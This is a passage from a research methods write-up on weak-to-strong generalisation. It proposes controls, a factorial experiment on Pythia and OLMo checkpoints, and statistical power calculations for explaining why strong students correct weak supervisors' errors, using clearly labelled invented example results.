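The experimenter can make the changes equal in size by fixing α on a separate task, then adjusting k and c until all three targets have the same KL divergence from the untrained student. The weak model's outputs can't be adjusted this way. Bao and colleagues found that accuracy at first rises almost linearly with the square root of the student's KL divergence from its starting point. Comparing all four students at equal KL divergence, as well as at the end of training, would show whether one arm did better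 only because its student moved further.

Suppose the student starts at 57% and the weak model scores 51%. The invented results below show two possible outcomes.

| Arm | If the direction helps | If confidence helps |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model's outputs | 51% | 51% |
| Weak model's change | 63% | 63% |
| Random change | 55% | 55% |
| Student's own outputs | 58% | 63% |

Published experiments usually compare the first two rows, but that comparison cannot distinguish these outcomes. It would be useful to add a fifth arm with the sign of the change reversed, which should lower the score if the change is a real direction of improvement. If the random arm gains as much as the arm with the real change, the cause must be something the arms share, such as longer answers.

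The experimenter should repeat the test with a student that starts below the weak model. Training on the weak model's outputs should then also raise the student's score, and the advantage of using the change should shrink. Preference training allows a similar test, in which the random arm swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs.

The rescaling method needs its own control with a random direction. Park and colleagues compared the weak model's change with two other directions, but neither was random. They limit the direction to the student's ten most likely tokens, so even a random direction would account for about a tenth of the gradient's squared length and might speed up learning a little.

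The whole test should run twice, once with a weak model before and after RL and once with two released models of different sizes. If the change between the two models beats the other targets only in the RL version, the student probably needs the verifier feedback contained in that change. If the change also beats them with the released pair, weak models can supply a useful direction without new ground-truth feedback.

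## Combining the tests in one experiment

Several explanations can pass the same test because they predict the same result. For example, if students become more accurate when random errors replace the supervisor's own, averaging can explain it, but so can neighbouring examples or a difference between the two models' features. An experimenter can separate more of the explanations by making several changes to the same models in one experiment, because explanations that predict the same result for one change may predict different results for another.

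### Why one change at a time is not enough

A change aimed at one cause often alters another:

- A later checkpoint has better features, but it usually has a higher ceiling too, and larger activations may let a probe learn faster.
- More weak labels provide more evidence, but they also mean more updates if the number of passes stays the same.
- A stronger penalty on the supervisor changes how many answers it gets wrong as well as which ones.
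- Removing the examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern usually makes the remaining labels less accurate.

The effect of one change can also depend on another. In the theory of Oh and colleagues, overtraining can do harm when data are plentiful but not necessarily when they are scarce. An experimenter who varied training length with only a few labels could therefore conclude that it doesn't matter.

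### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how each change should affect the correction rate, starting from a late checkpoint trained briefly on a few labels from an ordinary supervisor. A "richer student" receives some of the supervisor's own features, and an "earlier checkpoint" has the same ceiling as the late one.

| Explanation | Random errors | Better-regularised supervisor | Longer training | More weak labels | Richer student | Overlap removed | Earlier checkpoint |
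|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors average out | Up | Down | No change | Up | Down | No prediction | No prediction |
| Student cannot fit the errors | Up | No prediction | No change | Up | Down | No prediction | No prediction |
| Student's penalty makes up for the supervisor's | No prediction | Down, perhaps only in loss | No change | No prediction | No change | No prediction | No prediction |
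| Short training or few labels filter the errors | Up | No prediction | Down | Up, then down | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Neighbouring examples correct the errors | Up | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Down | No prediction |
| The two models' features differ | Up | No prediction | No change | Up | Down | No prediction | No prediction |
| Pretraining supplied the concept | No change | No prediction | No prediction | Up | Down | No change | Down |

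Most of these entries are inferences from the mechanisms, not published predictions. For example, the entry for averaging under a better-regularised supervisor assumes that a good penalty removes errors peculiar to one training sample, leaving fewer for the student to average out. The last row describes the strict version of the pretraining account, in which the labels only select a concept. The direction account has no row because it needs a second weak model, which none of these changes provides.

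The correction rate is normally measured on the test questions that the student's own supervisor gets wrong. Random errors don't come from a supervisor, so the random-error column uses the questions missed by the supervisor whose errors they replaced. Flipping test answers at random and counting how many the student "corrects" would be a mistake, because random flips are unrelated to difficulty. A student with 84% accuracy would correct about 84% of them whatever it had learned.

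The experiment should also record loss, because the student's penalty improves only squared error in the basic setting of Moniri and Hassani.

Five of the seven explanations predict that random errors will raise the correction rate, so that result on its own would rule out little. Longer training, removing overlap and using an earlier checkpoint are more informative, because for each of these changes only one explanation predicts a fall in the correction rate. The rows for "cannot fit the errors" and "features differ" are identical. Different features are one reason a student might be unable to fit the errors, and none of these changes can show whether there is another reason.

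### A factorial design

Nobody has reported running the experiment proposed below, and the sizes given are suggestions. The experiment extends the checkpoint study by Yao and colleagues and uses the same openly available models.

A factorial design includes every combination of the factors' levels. Five factors with two levels each give 32 combinations. To estimate the effect of one factor, the experimenter compares the 16 combinations at one level with the 16 at the other, so every run contributes to all five estimates.

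| Factor | One level | Other level |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Earlier checkpoints | Later checkpoints with the same ceiling |
| Label errors | The supervisor's own | The same number in each class, placed at random |
| Training | A short run of fixed length | The best possible fit to the labels |
| Weak labels | 250 | 8,000 |
| Added features | 50 from an unrelated small model | 50 from the supervisor |

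The student is a linear probe on the 500 leading principal components of the strong model's activations, plus the 50 added features. These 550 features are more than the 250 labels in the smaller training set and far fewer than the 8,000 in the larger one. The experimenter trains the probe with squared error and, where many solutions fit equally well, takes the one with the smallest weights. The short run has the same number of updates for both training sets.

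Theory suggests that there is some leeway in when to stop the short run. In the random-feature networks analysed in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, a range of stopping times produces a large gain, as long as the supervisor can represent every part of the target. Comparing only two training lengths can show that length matters, but not which length produces the largest gain.

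The supervisor's penalty and the overlap need separate, smaller comparisons at the same checkpoints. Changing the penalty also changes the accuracy of the labels, which the main design holds fixed. Overlapping examples can be too rare to fill a large training set, and Shin and colleagues note that a training set with a high share of them must then be smaller. The overlap comparison might therefore have to use only 600 labels on each side.

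Pythia-6.9B can be the first student, with Pythia-1B as its supervisor. Each level of pretraining should include three neighbouring checkpoints, because a single one may be unrepresentative. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that an intermediate OLMo3-32B checkpoint switched repeatedly between matching surface patterns and generalising as its pretraining continued on randomly chosen data. Averaging the results from the three checkpoints reduces the influence of such a switch, although neighbouring checkpoints are too closely related to count as independent repetitions.

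One replicate requires 96 probes for the main design (16 combinations of the other factors at six checkpoints) and 24 for the two smaller comparisons. Ten replicates require 1,200 probes per dataset. This is feasible because each checkpoint processes the texts only once, and all its probes use the stored activations. Each replicate starts with a new supervisor, trained on a new sample of true labels.

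The order of the work matters because early results can influence later choices:

1. Run a pilot on a dataset that plays no further part. Use it to choose the layer, the length of the short run and the number of true labels that gives a supervisor with about 70% accuracy.
2. Measure the ceilings of many checkpoints, choose the earlier and later groups, and measure both again on new questions.
3. Write down the predictions, the main comparisons, the smallest effect that would matter (one point, say) and the reasons for excluding a run.
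4. Complete one replicate before starting the next, with its combinations in random order. If the computing budget runs out, the finished replicates still form a balanced experiment.
5. Stop after ten replicates, or continue to twenty if the 95% interval for the main interaction extends more than two points either side of the estimate. This rule looks only at the precision of the estimate, so the experimenter cannot stop when a favoured explanation happens to be ahead.
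6. Confirm the main results with full fine-tuning.
7. Repeat the experiment with OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, without changing any settings.

The third step also has to limit the number of comparisons. Five factors have five average effects and ten pairwise interactions. If none of these were real and the tests were independent, testing all 15 at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 54% of the time.

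### Probes first, then fine-tuning

Linear probes are a reasonable place to start. Burns and colleagues found that probes and fine-tuned models showed similar trends, and the confidence loss first looked promising in experiments with probes. EleutherAI had less success with probes, and a few had extremely low PGRs. EleutherAI's probes worked slightly better on the middle layers than on early or late ones, but Yao and colleagues used the last layer, so the pilot should compare layers.

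Fine-tuning every combination would take too much compute. The confirmation can use the two levels of pretraining and the two kinds of error, with one checkpoint per level and five replicates of each combination, for a total of 20 runs. If the learning rate is constant, the experimenter can also test the length of training by saving each student after the short run and again at the end. Training ends when the loss on the weak labels has improved by less than 1% over a full pass. The experimenter may not use true labels to decide when to stop.

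Twenty runs are enough to confirm an effect of six or seven points, but not a two-point effect. The plan should therefore state which probe results the fine-tuning is meant to confirm.

### An invented two-by-two result

Suppose the weak labels are 70% accurate in all four cells of the table below. Each invented number is the student's gain in accuracy over its labels, in percentage points.

| Label errors | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Difference |
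|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's own | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Random | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| Difference | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The average effect of pretraining is (7 + 5) / 2 = 6 points. The average effect of replacing the supervisor's errors with random ones is (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 points. The interaction is 7 − 5 = 2 points, so later pretraining helps by 2 points more when the errors come from a real supervisor than when they are random.

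If both students trained with the supervisor's errors retain 94% of its right answers, the retention and correction formula converts these gains to correction rates of about 17% for the early checkpoint and 41% for the late one.

The interaction could show how pretraining helps. If a later checkpoint simply learned better from any labels, its advantage would be about the same for both kinds of error. A larger advantage when the errors are the supervisor's would suggest that pretraining also makes a student less likely to copy another model's mistakes.

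Two points are not enough to establish this with 5,000 independent test questions per cell. The four accuracies are 78%, 71%, 84% and 79%, so the standard error of the interaction is:

√[(0.78 × 0.22 + 0.71 × 0.29 + 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.79 × 0.21) / 5,000] ≈ 0.012

The standard error of the interaction is about 1.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 4.3, so the data are compatible with no interaction. The two average effects have standard errors half as large, about 0.6 points, because each is the average of two differences, while the interaction is one difference minus another. Effects of six and seven points are far larger than sampling error would explain.

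If the questions are independent, each cell would need about 13,300 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of two points.

### What paired questions and more runs would add

It is cheaper to give all four students the same questions. For each question, the experimenter scores every student 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then calculates:

(late − early with the supervisor's errors) − (late − early with random errors)

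The interaction is the average of this number over all questions. A question that all four students get right, or all four get wrong, contributes zero, so differences in difficulty largely cancel. If the scores of each pair of students have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which reduces it from 1.2 to 0.8 points. The interval is then about 0.4 to 3.6.

That interval excludes zero, but it applies only to these four trained students. Another supervisor or another order of examples would produce different ones. Suppose that repeated runs of the same cell vary with a standard deviation of one point. With one run per cell, this variation alone gives the interaction a standard error of √4 = 2 points. If the two sources of error are independent, their squares add:

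| Test questions | Runs per cell | Error from questions | Error from runs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 different ones per cell | 1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| The same 5,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| The same 5,000 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| The same 5,000 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| The same 20,000 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With one run per cell, pairing the questions hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from training. With 20 runs per cell, an interaction of two points is just distinguishable from zero, and more questions become worth adding. Fewer runs may be enough if all four students in a replicate share a supervisor and an order of examples, because some of the variation then cancels. The experimenter can check this by calculating the interaction in each replicate and measuring how much it varies.

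The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the invented example, later pretraining multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.45 with the supervisor's errors and by 1.40 with random errors, so there is almost no interaction on the odds scale. Either scale is valid, but the experimenter has to choose one before seeing the results.

### How confounds would show

Unequal ceilings can even reverse a conclusion. Suppose the experimenter had not matched the checkpoints, and the ceilings were 80% for the early one and 88% for the late one. With random errors, the early student would gain 9 of a possible 10 points, a PGR of 90%, and the late student 14 of 18, or 78%. Later pretraining would raise the gain in points but lower the PGR. With the supervisor's errors, it would raise both, and the PGR would go from 10% to 44%. If points and PGR disagree, the ceilings are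 affecting the comparison, and the experimenter can resolve the disagreement only by comparing checkpoints with equal ceilings.

An experimenter can detect unequal label accuracy before any training by counting the wrong "yes" labels and wrong "no" labels separately in each cell. If one set is more accurate, the experimenter can remove some of its correctly labelled examples, then reduce the other set to the same size without changing its accuracy. If the effect then disappears, label accuracy was the cause. Flipping extra labels at random would also equalise the accuracy, but it would add the kind of error that students resist most easily.

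Choosing checkpoints with true labels inflates some arms more than others. For students much larger than their supervisors, Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the true peak, instead of using weak labels to decide when to stop, added about 15 points of PGR under plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss. An experimenter who selected the best checkpoint in both arms would therefore understate the advantage of the confidence loss by about 10 points. The experimenter can check for this problem by scoring every student again at its preset stopping point, because any effect that appears only at the selected checkpoints comes from the selection.

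Pretraining may also change how closely a student can fit its labels, whatever the labels are. If so, an apparent effect of pretraining could be an effect of regularisation. To check, the experimenter can train students from both checkpoints on labels chosen by coin flip. A fully trained linear probe with 550 features and 8,000 of these labels fits about 550 / 8,000 = 7% of their variation, whatever the features mean. The checkpoints can therefore differ only in the short training run, where a difference would show that one checkpoint learns faster. Fine-tuning does not fix this share, so the coin-flip test is more important there.

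### Which results would refute an explanation

This experiment can refute only the claim that a mechanism matters for these models and tasks, not the mathematical proofs. A statistically nonsignificant effect isn't enough to refute that claim, because the experiment may have been too small. The 95% interval should lie entirely within one point of zero, because one point is the smallest effect treated as important in the plan. This precision is easier to reach for average effects than for interactions.

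| Explanation | Would refute it here | Would only limit its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Errors average out | Students correct errors that nearly all supervisors share as often as errors peculiar to one | Random errors produce much better students than the supervisor's errors do |
| Student cannot fit the errors, or the features differ | Giving the student half of the supervisor's features changes nothing | Shared features matter only after full training |
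| Student's penalty makes up for the supervisor's | Tuning the supervisor's penalty leaves the student's gain in loss unchanged | The gain shrinks but part of it remains |
| Short training or few labels filter the errors | Students trained fully on 8,000 labels gain just as much | The gain falls for probes but not for fine-tuned students |
| Neighbouring examples correct the errors | Removing overlap does not reduce accuracy on questions with only a hard pattern | Removing it matters only at the earlier checkpoints |
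| Pretraining supplied the concept | Later checkpoints correct no more errors, even when their ceilings are higher | Later checkpoints correct more errors only when their ceilings are higher |

The first row needs no extra training, because the ten replicates already provide the ten supervisors that the test for shared errors requires.

As in the earlier test of overlapping features, the second row needs a check with a few fully trained students that receive all of the supervisor's features. If these students still show a substantial gain, the comparison with half the features is weak evidence.

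A null result for overlap may also be misleading, because the method for detecting overlapping examples makes mistakes. If it cannot distinguish them from easy examples, removing the ones it flags will change nothing even if the mechanism is real. The test with edited film reviews avoids this problem because the experimenter knows exactly which words the supervisor uses. That test should also give a null result before anyone calls the overlap explanation refuted.

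The pretraining account has the opposite problem, because matching the ceilings may remove what pretraining contributes. A probe's ceiling depends on how directly the model represents the answer. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found that this property strongly predicted how well models generalised to new subjects after fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across models. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for four other properties, including how well the model already recalled the facts. The study did not use weak labels, but it suggests that two checkpoints with the same probe ceiling may already share most of what pretraining provides. If they perform alike, that refutes only the claim that pretraining helps in some further way.

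By these rules, the invented two-by-two result would count against the strict selection account but not the broader one. If the labels only pointed to a concept that the late checkpoint already had, it should not matter which labels were wrong. But random errors raised that student's gain from 8 to 14 points. The six-point average effect of pretraining would still show that pretraining contributes something.

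The experiment can also test whether limited training alone is enough to explain the effect. Early stopping cannot give the student a pattern that the supervisor was unable to represent, but pretraining may already have done so. The experimenter could therefore train the small model on far more true labels and note which questions it still gets wrong. If students of the original supervisors answer many of those questions correctly, something other than short training must be contributing.

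Following these rules doesn't justify applying a result to tasks outside the experiment. More test questions make the estimate for one dataset more precise, but researchers making a claim about language tasks in general have to treat each dataset as a single observation, as EleutherAI did when it compared losses.
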